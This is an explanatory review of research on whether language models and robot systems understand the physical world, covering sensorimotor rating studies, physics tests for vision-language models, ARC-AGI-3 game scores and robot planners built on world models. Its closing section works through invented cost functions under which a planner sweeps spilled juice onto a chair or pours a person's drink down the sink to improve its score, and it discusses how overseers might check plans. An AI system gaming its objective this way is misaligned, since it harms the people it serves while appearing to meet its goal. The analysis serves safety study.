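Asking a language model about things that people know through their bodies can show what ordinary text leaves out. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, for example by how exciting a flower is and how much they experience it through smell or through movements of the torso. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same questions about roughly 4,400 words.

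The models' ratings matched people's fairly well on most non-sensory questions, such as those about emotion and familiarity, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. The team also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions, four of 24 on the senses, and two of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement cases.

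GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, were closer to people on questions related to vision. This fits the idea that images supply some of what text lacks, but these models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

Newer models have closed much of the gap for the senses but not for movement. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on ratings of 751 nouns from a different study. The table shows the correlation with people's ratings for four of the models, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

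| Model | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Larger models did much better on the senses. Google's open Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion. Its movement score rose only from 0.49 to 0.61, and some other model families got worse at movement as they grew. But the movement score comes from a single question, so it is limited evidence of what models know about action. It is also hard to judge how far the best models are from people overall. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.76 across all the questions. Chlapanis and colleagues give the expected agreement between two groups of people as 0.89 in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix, and the model nearly matches the second figure.

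The same models did far worse when asked to say what came to mind for abstract words like "justice". They produced too many word associations and too few feelings, and no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37. So a model can often give a human-like answer about an experience when the question names it, but may not mention that experience unprompted. This is relevant to planning because the prompt may not ask about a detail that matters, such as whether the sponge is dripping.

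A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that the models contain more information than their ratings show. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on about 1,600 others. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar in sensation and movement, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the model's answers in English about movement.

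The ratings of the first set of words don't contain the answers for the second. If the model now rates "shouter" highly for hearing and for the mouth, most of that information must have come from its original training, and fine-tuning taught the model to express it as a rating. This effect has limits, since training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely helped.

But even perfect ratings would show only that a model can predict what people report about their experience. A model could learn from novels that people handle glasses carefully without being able to predict which nudge will tip one over. Tests with pictures and videos come closer to measuring whether a model can make that kind of physical prediction.

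### Poured water and leaning towers

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Jean Piaget described how children learn that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test for 112 vision-language models, which take images and text as input. A model receives three to 16 frames from a video in which someone pours liquid, reshapes playdough, spreads out a row of coins or moves a straw. It then has to choose whether the quantity is the same, larger or smaller.

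Each video has a matching version in which the quantity does change, for example because some of the water stays in the first glass. Without these versions, a model could score 100% by always answering "the same". The table gives the results for three leading models and for people shown the same frames.

| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 41% |
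| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 37% |
| People | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Each question has three options, so random guessing would get both twins right about 11% of the time, not the 33% that Luo and colleagues treat as chance. The best models therefore use some of the visual evidence, and "cannot" in the title is too strong for them. It fairly describes most of the others, since 82 of the 112 models got both twins right less than 10% of the time.

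When the team replaced the frames with blank images, the models answered "the same" about 86% of the time on questions where the quantity really was unchanged, compared with about 60% with the real frames. The models had evidently learned from text that pouring doesn't change an amount of water, or at least that this is the usual answer to such questions. But they couldn't reliably check the principle against a video and notice the water left behind in the glass. In one open model that the team examined more closely, wrong answers of "the same" were associated with more attention to the first frame and less to the later ones.

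So this failure suggests that these models connect what they learned from text too weakly to the images they receive. It isn't good evidence that text lacks the relevant physics. Giving the models more frames didn't consistently help. Among the open models, size made no difference to accuracy on the unchanged quantities and only a modest difference on the changed ones.

Models may need to learn physics by acting rather than watching, as infants do when they drop their toys. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on pictures of block towers. Its tasks included judging whether a tower was stable and choosing how far to move a misplaced block. One group of models learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on the resulting tower, and another learned from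 examples of the right answer.

Both methods worked very well on the task a model was trained on. After 10,000 training steps, models trained to judge stability by trial and error were right 94% of the time, and those trained on examples were right 97% of the time. Neither method taught the model much that carried over to other tasks. A model trained to centre a misplaced block on top of a tower earned the maximum reward of 20, but it scored slightly below zero when the block started on the floor beside the tower, which only increased the distance it had to be moved. On photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, which is worse than people.

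Probes could predict from the network's activity whether a tower was stable, even before this training. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that the model has the competence but doesn't use it. They also point out that a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to tell whether the tower is stable, so the probe may be detecting those pixels rather than anything like an understanding of balance.

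Interaction may still help despite this result. In the main experiment, the model gave a single answer, received a number as its reward, and never saw what happened to the tower, whereas a child who drops a toy watches it fall. In a further experiment, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing its own, and it still failed to transfer what it had learned to the single-picture version. That is somewhat stronger evidence that interaction doesn't help, but the model still had far less experience than a child gets from an afternoon with blocks.

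Both studies tested models well behind the current ones. The leading systems in the water test date from 2025, and the largest model in the block study had 32 billion parameters. The results show what particular training methods failed to produce, but they are weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Networks trained only on video aren't an obvious remedy, since V-JEPA 2 also did poorly on the realistic scenes in IntPhys 2.

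### Mathematics and exact checking

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from abstract reasoning. In 2026, systems built on language models settled major open problems in mathematics. They didn't learn to do this by watching objects fall or moving an arm. The results also count against LeCun's argument that errors build up word by word, since a single bad step can ruin a long proof.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a set of unfamiliar computer games as a test for AI, argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field under two conditions. The underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide an exact measure of whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions, which helps explain models' success in the field. Models can learn mathematics from textbooks and papers, and a computer program can check every step of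 a proof written in a formal language.

Exact checking helps during training, when a model can attempt a problem many times and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what worked in the attempts that pass. It also helps later, when a system can search through thousands of possible arguments and discard the ones that fail. If only one attempt in 1,000 leads to a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts would include at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time. The system would need a reliable checker to identify it, because otherwise it would have no safe way to choose among 5,000 plausible arguments.

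A kitchen robot can generate many plans for moving a glass, but no program can certify that a plan will leave the glass upright. The robot can try a plan and risk knocking the glass over, or it can use a world model to predict the result. The world model then checks plans much as a proof checker checks proofs, except that it is learned and can be wrong.

The mathematical results refute the general claim that reasoning has to develop from a model of the physical world. They don't refute the narrower claim about robots, because a system could prove theorems about fluid flow and still misjudge how far a puddle will spread when a sponge hits it.

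### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning about a new world, because the agent starts without knowing the rules or the goal. Each game uses a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The agent has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. It has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, so an agent can't rely on knowing that a key opens a door.

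Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a good human player:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones count for nothing. A total of 79% therefore doesn't mean that the agent won 79% of the games. An agent could get that score by finishing every level with about an eighth more actions than the human baseline.

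When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. According to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

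The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show how much the setup matters. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward notes it selects, while the adapted setup also preserves its reasoning from one action to the next. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the low score to a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

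The scores from March probably understated what the models of that time could do. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test based on games with hidden rules, translated five of the ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. ARC Prize found that a specially designed set of tools and instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the rise in scores since March may therefore come from better ways of reading the grid and keeping track of earlier moves, rather than from better reasoning about rules.

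Training aimed at this kind of game is another possible cause. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hadn't explained the jump with Opus 5, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors. ARC Prize had already suspected something similar with its older puzzles, after Gemini 3 used their standard colour code without being told it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to guard against this by differing from the public ones in rules as well as layout. Practice on thousands of similar games could still help an agent explore efficiently, but the agent would have to work out the rules of each new game itself.

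Despite these doubts, the change since March is large, and it undermines a stronger claim than the mathematical results do. The games require an agent to act, observe what changes, predict what its next action will do and correct the prediction when it is wrong. This is predictive grounding in a very small world, and it requires neither a body nor a separately trained world model. The agent may keep part of its model in words, since a note such as "the blue square slides until it hits a wall" is a prediction it can test with its next move. We can't tell from the scores how much the agent relies on such notes, or whether it compares several possible moves before choosing one.

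Results from these games also can't show that text alone is enough, because current models train on images and practise in software environments as well. Some of the games involve gravity or bouncing, but this follows exact rules that a programmer wrote, so one or two observations can be enough to learn how a coloured square falls. How a real glass moves depends on its weight, how wet the table is and exactly where the gripper touches it, which a camera image reveals only in part. The games also pause while the agent thinks, and the agent can undo a bad move, whereas a robot can't undo breaking a glass.

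## The two approaches tested on the same tasks, and combined

Recent tests mostly compare predictive systems to VLAs rather than to SayCan, which is now four years old. The table covers SayCan, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.7 (Ai et al.), and V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's planner with a learned world model.

| | SayCan | π0.7 | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links it to the world | Estimates of each skill's chance of success | Camera images, and movements learned from recordings | Predictions of the scene after a proposed movement |
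| When new observations can correct it | Before each skill | Two or three times a second | After each movement, with about 16 seconds of planning in between |
| How far ahead it looks | One skill, with the order of later steps coming from text | About a second of movement, plus a picture of the finished subtask | One or a few movements |
| How a person gives the goal | In words | In words | In one or more pictures |
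| How failure shows | The plan continues although a skill has failed | The robot makes a wrong movement, with no score to explain it | The next image differs from the prediction, if the latent state includes what went wrong |

π0.7's picture of the finished subtask doesn't depend on the robot's movement. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of a particular movement, so only its prediction errors can reveal a mistake about physics.

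### A full glass at the edge of the table

Suppose a robot has to wipe a table with a full glass at the edge. In this thought experiment, each system's design suggests how it would behave.

SayCan would first need a wiping skill, which its robot didn't have. With one, it would probably rate "wipe the table" as useful and feasible, since the glass doesn't stop the gripper from moving a sponge. A language model could easily suggest moving the glass first, but SayCan's language model receives no camera image, so it has no information about the glass unless the person mentions it.

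π0.7 receives images that show the glass, and its high-level policy could write "move the glass" as the first subtask. Whether it does so depends on its training data. Nothing in the system compares a wipe that stops short of the glass with one that doesn't.

V-JEPA 2-AC could make that comparison if its latent state includes the glass and its training data included falling objects. The result would depend on the goal picture. If the picture shows a dry table with the glass still at the edge, a plan that knocks the glass off scores poorly. But if it shows a dry, empty table, pushing the glass onto the floor and out of view brings the scene closer to the goal.

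### Planning towards a sentence

Stating the goal in words avoids the need for a picture. The Grounded World Model, or GWM, which Li and colleagues built, does this by making its predictions inside a network that other researchers had already trained to match videos with text. One round of planning works like this:

1. A renderer draws the robot's arm at several points along a candidate movement, with everything else black.
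2. The pre-trained encoder turns these drawings and the current camera image into a latent state.
3. A predictor, the only part that Li and colleagues trained, outputs the latent state of the video that should follow. It has to work out how the objects respond, because the drawings show only the arm.
4. The pre-trained network condenses the predicted video into a vector z, and the instruction and current image into a vector g.
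5. The planner computes cost = −cos(z, g) for each candidate. The robot starts the candidate with the lowest cost and plans again after a second.

Li and colleagues tested GWM on WISER, a simulated benchmark they designed to separate knowledge from movement. It covers 24 categories of knowledge, such as food, animals, landmarks and numbers. Each scene has four cubes and three printed pictures, and each task is an instruction to put one cube on one picture. This gives 12 tasks per scene, with 288 tasks for training and 288 for testing. The test tasks use new pictures, colours and descriptions, but need only the 12 movements that appear in training. A system can therefore solve every test task by recognising which cube and picture the instruction refers to and repeating a movement it knows.

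The team fine-tuned ten existing robot models, which it groups together as VLAs, on the same 1,728 demonstrations.

| System | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | 92% | 87% |
| InstructVLA, the best of the ten | 89% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 99% | 26% |
| Motus | 72% | 14% |
| Average of the ten | 90% | 22% |

The VLAs generally still moved well in the test scenes, but took the wrong cube or put it on the wrong picture. π0 solved every training task but only 8% of the test tasks, about the rate expected from picking one of the 12 movements at random.

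Two features of the test helped GWM. Its planner chose from 12 complete movements, while the VLAs had to produce their own. This probably made little difference, given how well the VLAs moved. The wording of the instructions mattered more. The team gave GWM each instruction in two parts, "pick up" and "place", and switched from the first to the second when the gripper touched the cube. With the whole instruction, GWM's score fell from 87% to 73%. InstructVLA did worse with split instructions, so its score of 47% is for whole instructions. When both receive the whole instruction, GWM leads by 26 points rather than 40.

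### How much the pre-trained network contributes

To separate knowledge from prediction, Li and colleagues gave the planner the true future of each candidate movement instead of the predicted one. They repeated this with several pre-trained networks.

| Pre-trained network | Test score with true futures | Test score with predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% | 87% |
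| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% | – |
| Perception Encoder | 0% | – |

The planner fails if the pre-trained network is poor, even when it has perfect knowledge of the future. The predictor is just as necessary, since GWM scored only 9% without it. The planner's success therefore can't be divided into a share for each. The pre-trained network supplies the knowledge of what a landmark looks like, and the predictor that of which movement puts the cube on it.

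The 2-billion-parameter result also weakens the comparison with VLAs. InstructVLA was built from a vision-language model of that size, while GWM used one four times as large. The smaller Qwen network reached only 33% with true futures, below InstructVLA's 47%. So WISER doesn't show that planning with a world model beats a VLA when both start from pre-trained models of the same size.

VLAs seem not to use all the abilities of the vision-language models they are built on. Before fine-tuning, InstructVLA's vision-language model identified the right destination picture in 81% of the test tasks, but the finished VLA moved to the right one in 51%. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages the link between words and images, and they avoid the problem by leaving the pre-trained network unchanged. They caution that identifying a picture and moving to it are different tasks, so the two figures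 don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

A world model alone doesn't avoid the problem either. With the candidate movements described by numbers instead of drawings, GWM scored 74% on the training tasks and 24% on the test tasks, much like the VLAs. A version that generated a full video of each future scored 17%, because the videos looked plausible but didn't follow the movements they were supposed to show. With drawings, GWM scored 83% on a different robot arm without further training.

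### GWM against a planner with hand-built geometry

Li and colleagues then trained GWM on real and simulated robot recordings and tested it in a more realistic simulated scene. They ran five trials of each of 14 instructions, such as "pick up the thing you could eat". One of the systems they compared it with, TiPToP, divides the work more like SayCan. It uses a Gemini Robotics-ER model to turn the request into a symbolic goal, and a conventional planner with hand-built geometry to work out the movements.

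GWM completed all 70 trials, TiPToP 66 and V-JEPA 2-AC 25. π0.5 completed 37 under a lenient rule that counted a pick if the object ever left the table, and 7 under the rule used for the other systems. In many of its failed picks, π0.5 lifted the right object and then dropped it, so its low score is a poor measure of whether it understood the instructions.

V-JEPA 2-AC received a goal image for each task and chose from the same candidate movements as GWM. It succeeded in every trial where the right answer was the bowl or the green bin and failed in all the others. A planner that ignored the goal and always chose those two would get the same score.

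On a real arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 picks and placements, and TiPToP completed 52. These results are too close to favour either system, and they come from very few scenes. GWM's performance also depended on the camera's position. With the camera on the opposite side of the simulated table, GWM failed all five trials with "the yellow object", whose target looked small and shadowed.

To give TiPToP a new skill, someone has to define new symbols for it, whereas GWM needs only a supply of suitable candidate movements. When the team provided pulling movements for three drawers, GWM chose the right one in five of six tasks. In another test, GWM had to search for its own movement to push a named cube with a fingertip. It moved the cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved the wrong cube.

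A robot using GWM could still break the glass at the edge of the table. GWM scores a predicted video by how well it matches "wipe the table", and a video in which the robot wipes thoroughly and the glass falls might match very well.

### Models that generate a video and move to match it

World action models (WAMs) also use prediction. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), they are video models adapted by training on future observations as well as actions. Most VLAs start instead from a model trained on text and still images.

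DreamZero is a WAM with 14 billion parameters, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA. It learns the joint probability of a video and the movements that go with it:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | video, past)

The first factor describes how the scene should change if the robot follows the instruction, and the second describes which movements would produce that change. An explicit world model instead predicts the result of a proposed action. DreamZero generates a single future and moves to match it, so it doesn't compare the futures of several candidate movements.

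Skipping the search makes DreamZero fast enough to control a robot directly. It generates 1.6 seconds of video and movement at a time, about seven times a second. After each stretch of movement, it replaces the generated frames with real ones from the camera, so errors in the video don't build up.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The scores below are the average share of a task that the robot completed.

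| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks | 62% | 27% |
| Two-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks | 40% | 16% |
| One-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks | 49% | 33% |

The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. But partial credit overstates DreamZero's ability. On the one-armed robot, it fully completed unfamiliar tasks in nine of 40 attempts, compared with five for GR00T N1.6 and three for π0.5.

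It's hard to tell how much of the lead comes from predicting video, because the systems differ in several other ways:

- **Data.** All three trained on the same recordings, about 500 hours for the two-armed robot. The VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours from other robots, which should have favoured them. But the team had deliberately collected varied recordings with little repetition, and VLAs usually learn from many repeated demonstrations. After further training on repeated demonstrations of three jobs, DreamZero was clearly ahead only at packing fruit, and about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables.
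- **Size.** In a shorter training run, DreamZero scored 50% on easy tasks with 14 billion parameters and 21% with 5 billion. VLAs of both sizes scored 0%, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. However, those VLAs had no earlier robot training, without which the smaller VLAs also scored close to zero in the main tests.
- **Compute.** The team matched the number of training steps and the examples per step. This doesn't match the total computation, since a step that includes generating video usually costs more. DreamZero also needs two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors to run at its full speed, whereas some VLAs run almost three times as fast on consumer graphics cards.

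Another experiment gives more direct, if limited, support to LeCun's argument that video is the obvious place to look for more data. The team showed DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, with no record of the movements as robot actions. Its average score on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%. With 20 minutes of video of another robot, it rose to 55%. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. DreamZero also still needed robot recordings to learn how to move.

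### A robot that copies an imagined hand

Chen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT, Berkeley and Harvard went further in separating video from movement in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025). Given a photograph and an instruction, a 14-billion-parameter model generates a three-second video, usually of a human hand doing the task. Other software reconstructs the hand's position in three dimensions, converts it into positions for a robot hand or gripper, and moves the arm accordingly.

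John (2026), in *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, quotes Yilun Du, one of the researchers: "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves." This is close to LeCun's premise about text, but Du's group generates pixels, which LeCun wants to avoid doing.

To test the video model, the group asked outsiders to photograph everyday scenes and propose tasks, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. On 100 of these tasks, 59% of the generated videos showed the task done plausibly, compared with 39% for Wan 2.1, the general video model the group had started from.

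On a real arm with a gripper, the system succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts at four ordinary tasks, compared with five for π0 and none for OpenVLA, two VLAs from 2024. With new objects or scenes it succeeded in 13 of 40, compared with one for π0 and none for OpenVLA, a lead too large to be chance. Both of the system's success rates are still low. With a robot hand it wiped a table in eight of ten attempts, in a test that didn't include the VLAs. Preparing the video model took about two weeks on 128 NVIDIA H100 processors.

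The experiment also combines video with language. The model takes written instructions, and Chen and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write many of the captions for its training videos and to expand the test instructions. The experiment shows the benefit of adding video to what a model learns from language, not the benefit of learning about the world first and adding language later.

### Where VLAs still do better

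Other comparisons between WAMs and VLAs give mixed results. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, *Fast-WAM* reports average scores of 92% for LingBot-VA, a WAM, and 80% for π0.5. The order reverses on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes things like the lighting, camera position and wording of instructions after training. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports scores on that test of 86% for π0.5 and 70% for LingBot-VA.

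This seems to contradict the DreamZero results, but the tests may measure different kinds of generalisation. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 leads largely because it copes better with changes of background (95% against 53%) and camera (75% against 41%). LingBot-VA does slightly better when the robot starts in a different position. Training on huge numbers of varied photographs may help a VLA ignore visual changes such as a new tablecloth, while training on video may help a WAM make new movements. That would fit both sets of results, though the LIBERO-Plus figures come from several papers and the models also differ in their robot data. That difference could matter a good deal, since Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, found in controlled tests that pre-training a WAM on recordings of people and robots mainly improves its performance in unfamiliar conditions.

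*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared WAMs and VLAs in simulation and found that WAMs often disturbed the surrounding objects less. The researchers describe this as an association and can't say whether predicting the future caused the difference.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested the causal question more directly in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026). They compared two versions of the same WAM, one of which left out the predicted future at run time. On familiar tasks the two scored within a point of each other. On LIBERO-Plus the version that kept the predicted future scored 68% and the other 54%, in line with what *iWAM* found in unfamiliar settings. The gap was widest, at 70% to 6%, on new tasks for which the models had seen videos but no robot actions.

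A WAM of this kind starts from random noise and turns it into a video over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the robot did about as well after one pass, when the input for the future frames was still pure noise, as after all ten. The network evidently has to start predicting the future, but it doesn't need the finished video to determine the robot's movements.

DreamZero depended more on the later passes. With one pass instead of four, its table-clearing score fell from 83% to 52%, although a version trained for a single pass reached 74%. In both systems, the video a person could watch contains more than the robot needs to act.

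### A language model proposes and a world model checks

Language models and world models have complementary weaknesses, so several groups have combined them. *Text2Motion*, the planner that beat a version of SayCan on the hook-and-box task, is an early example. It uses a language model to propose plausible steps and searches over predicted states to find grips and positions that make them feasible.

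In the glass example, such a system might consider "wipe the table" and "move the glass, then wipe the table", and predict that the first plan ends with the glass on the floor. It would still need a criterion for preferring the second. *Text2Motion* looks for the plan most likely to succeed, and both plans count as successes unless someone has defined success to include keeping the glass off the floor.

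The opposite arrangement can supply that preference. In FOREWARN, which Li and colleagues describe among the forerunners of GWM, a world model predicts several futures, and a vision-language model describes them in words and ranks them. Text contains ample evidence that people don't want their glasses broken, so the ranking could reflect this without a hand-written objective. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the glass stays upright, the vision-language model will rank a false future and have no independent way to detect the error.

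DreamZero may need a language planner for a different reason. It keeps only about six seconds of video in memory, and Ye and colleagues expect long tasks to require either a much longer memory or a separate planner. A planner that writes subtasks would divide the work as SayCan does, with a WAM in place of the fixed list of skills.

### A world model written by a language model

A world model doesn't have to come from video. Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models for Model-based Task Planning*, had GPT-4 write one in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL model lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For SayCan's one-armed robot, it might contain these rules:

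- "Pick up the can" requires an empty gripper. Afterwards, the gripper holds the can.
- "Open the drawer" requires an empty gripper. Afterwards, the drawer is open.
- "Put the can in the drawer" requires an open drawer and a gripper that holds the can. Afterwards, the can is in the drawer and the gripper is empty.

A classical planner, which searches through sequences of actions, can work out from these rules that the robot should open the drawer before picking up the can. SayCan took this order from examples in its prompt.

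GPT-4's first PDDL models contained mistakes. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to pass on corrections from software that checks PDDL and from people, who could read the models' rules in plain English. The corrected models covered more than 40 actions, and classical planners used them to solve 48 planning tasks.

The classical planner does the step-by-step reasoning in this system. GPT-4 contributes what it learned from text about what actions require and change. This counts against the broad version of LeCun's premise, because a model trained on text wrote a usable world model, although it needed correcting. But the rules describe facts such as "the drawer is open" and don't specify how hard to pull.

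The planner also guarantees only that a plan follows its rules. If no rule covers the risk of toppling a glass by wiping near the edge, the planner can return a formally correct plan that breaks the glass. TiPToP's tests on the real arm include a milder failure of this kind. TiPToP's hand-built geometry treats an open box as a solid block, and the system found no plan in any of five attempts to place something in a small yellow box. GWM's system, which measures the inside of a container, succeeded in four of five attempts.

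### Reasoning in learned symbols

PDDL symbols are precise, but someone or something has to choose them in advance. PhiZero, a system from July 2026, learns its symbols from video instead. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, call the result a "physical language". Three networks do the work:

1. A tokenizer compares successive moments in a video and records what changed as a series of symbols, from a vocabulary of 25,000. A four-second clip becomes 256 symbols.
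2. A reasoner receives the first frame and a short description of the intended action, and predicts the symbols one after another, as a language model predicts words.
3. A decoder, adapted from an existing video generator, turns the first frame and the symbols into a video.

The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the symbols can mainly encode what changes. Shang and colleagues took the symbols from a video of a human hand and gave them to the decoder with a first frame showing a robot hand. The robot hand in the generated video made similar movements.

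The second network does whatever reasoning PhiZero does, by predicting the future in intermediate steps before the decoder draws anything. But this network began as Qwen3-VL-4B, a model trained on images and text, so PhiZero doesn't show what reasoning would develop from video alone. It starts with a model already trained on language and then trains it to predict physical change, which reverses the order LeCun recommends.

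On Physics-IQ Verified, which compares generated videos with what really happened, PhiZero scored 41.2, and the video generator that became its decoder scored 21.2. Giving that generator more detailed written prompts raised its score only to 26.6. Shang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in ordinary language is too coarse for physical change. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PhiZero also trained on millions of extra clips. Leaving out only the simulated clips lowered its score to 37.7.

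PhiZero did much worse at recognising impossible events. It scored 56.3% on IntPhys 2, not far above chance and slightly below V-JEPA 2, which has no symbols or language.

A version of PhiZero can also take a gripper movement as input and predict the video that would follow, which makes it an explicit world model. A planner could use it to compare a wipe that stops short of the glass with one that reaches it. Shang and colleagues demonstrate these predictions with generated videos, but they don't have a robot use them to choose its actions.

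## Where goals sit and what overseers can check

A world model predicts outcomes but doesn't rate them, so a preference among them has to come from somewhere else. SayCan uses a language model to derive it from a request, while LeCun's design builds it into a cost function. The choice affects how a goal can go wrong and what a person can check before the robot moves.

### A sentence or a hard-wired cost

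SayCan puts the person's sentence into the prompt rather than storing a goal, so the goal is in effect however the language model interprets that sentence. This can go wrong before the robot's abilities matter. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a language model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may reply that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. But the language model also supplies many preferences that nobody stated. A model trained on text about spills will suggest a sponge rather than the person's sleeve, because people write about using sponges.

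In LeCun's design, the goal starts from the intrinsic cost. This module takes the current state, or a state predicted by the world model, and outputs a single number for the agent's "discomfort". His 2022 examples include a low cost when a legged robot stands up or when people nearby are happy, and a high cost near extreme heat or when the robot wields a dangerous tool. To prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, he doesn't allow learning or outside interference to change this module.

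The agent still has to do different things at different times, and this is the configurator's job. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, LeCun suggests that the configurator might only set the weights of several built-in terms:

cost(s) = u₁c₁(s) + u₂c₂(s) + … + u_k c_k(s)

Each cost term c is hard-wired, and its weight u depends on the task. Some of the terms would be safety guardrails. The post notes that LeCun specifies neither these terms nor how the configurator learns to set the weights, although the configurator is the only place where people could change the agent's motives. If no built-in term concerns tables, no choice of weights will express "wipe the table". The trained critic can't supply the missing term, because it learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

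### Liquid on the table

Suppose someone does write a term for tables, equal to the amount of liquid on the table. Suppose also that 100 ml of juice has spilled and the planner is comparing three plans (the numbers are invented). Cost A counts liquid on the table, cost B counts liquid on the table or floor, and cost C counts all liquid that isn't in a sponge or a sink.

| Plan | Table | Floor | Chair | Cost A | Cost B | Cost C |
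|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe with a sponge | 10 ml | 3 ml | 0 ml | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Sweep the juice over the edge | 2 ml | 98 ml | 0 ml | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweep the juice onto a chair | 2 ml | 0 ml | 98 ml | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Under cost A, both sweeping plans score better than using the sponge. Adding the floor to the cost rules out one of them, so the planner sweeps onto the chair. Under cost C, the sponge scores better than sweeping, but this cost also counts the 250 ml in the full glass at the edge of the table, so the planner can improve its score further by pouring the person's drink down the sink. The designer could add an exception for drinks that people want, but this requires a way to distinguish them from unwanted ones, such as this morning's cold tea.

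If a guardrail is another term in the sum, a good enough score on the rest of the plan can outweigh it. A fixed limit prevents this, but a rule that no more than 1 ml may reach the floor would forbid even the sponge, which drips 3 ml, and the robot would leave the spill alone.

In all these cases the world model's predictions are right, so improving them would not help. Better predictions would help with the separate problem of plans that exploit the model's mistakes.

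### Whether explicit planning makes the system safer

The 2022 post gives a fairly optimistic assessment of LeCun's design. It argues that a system that plans explicitly, using a model that only predicts, is easier to inspect than one that turns images directly into actions. If people can understand the model's latent states, they can see what the agent is about to do and check the plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out.

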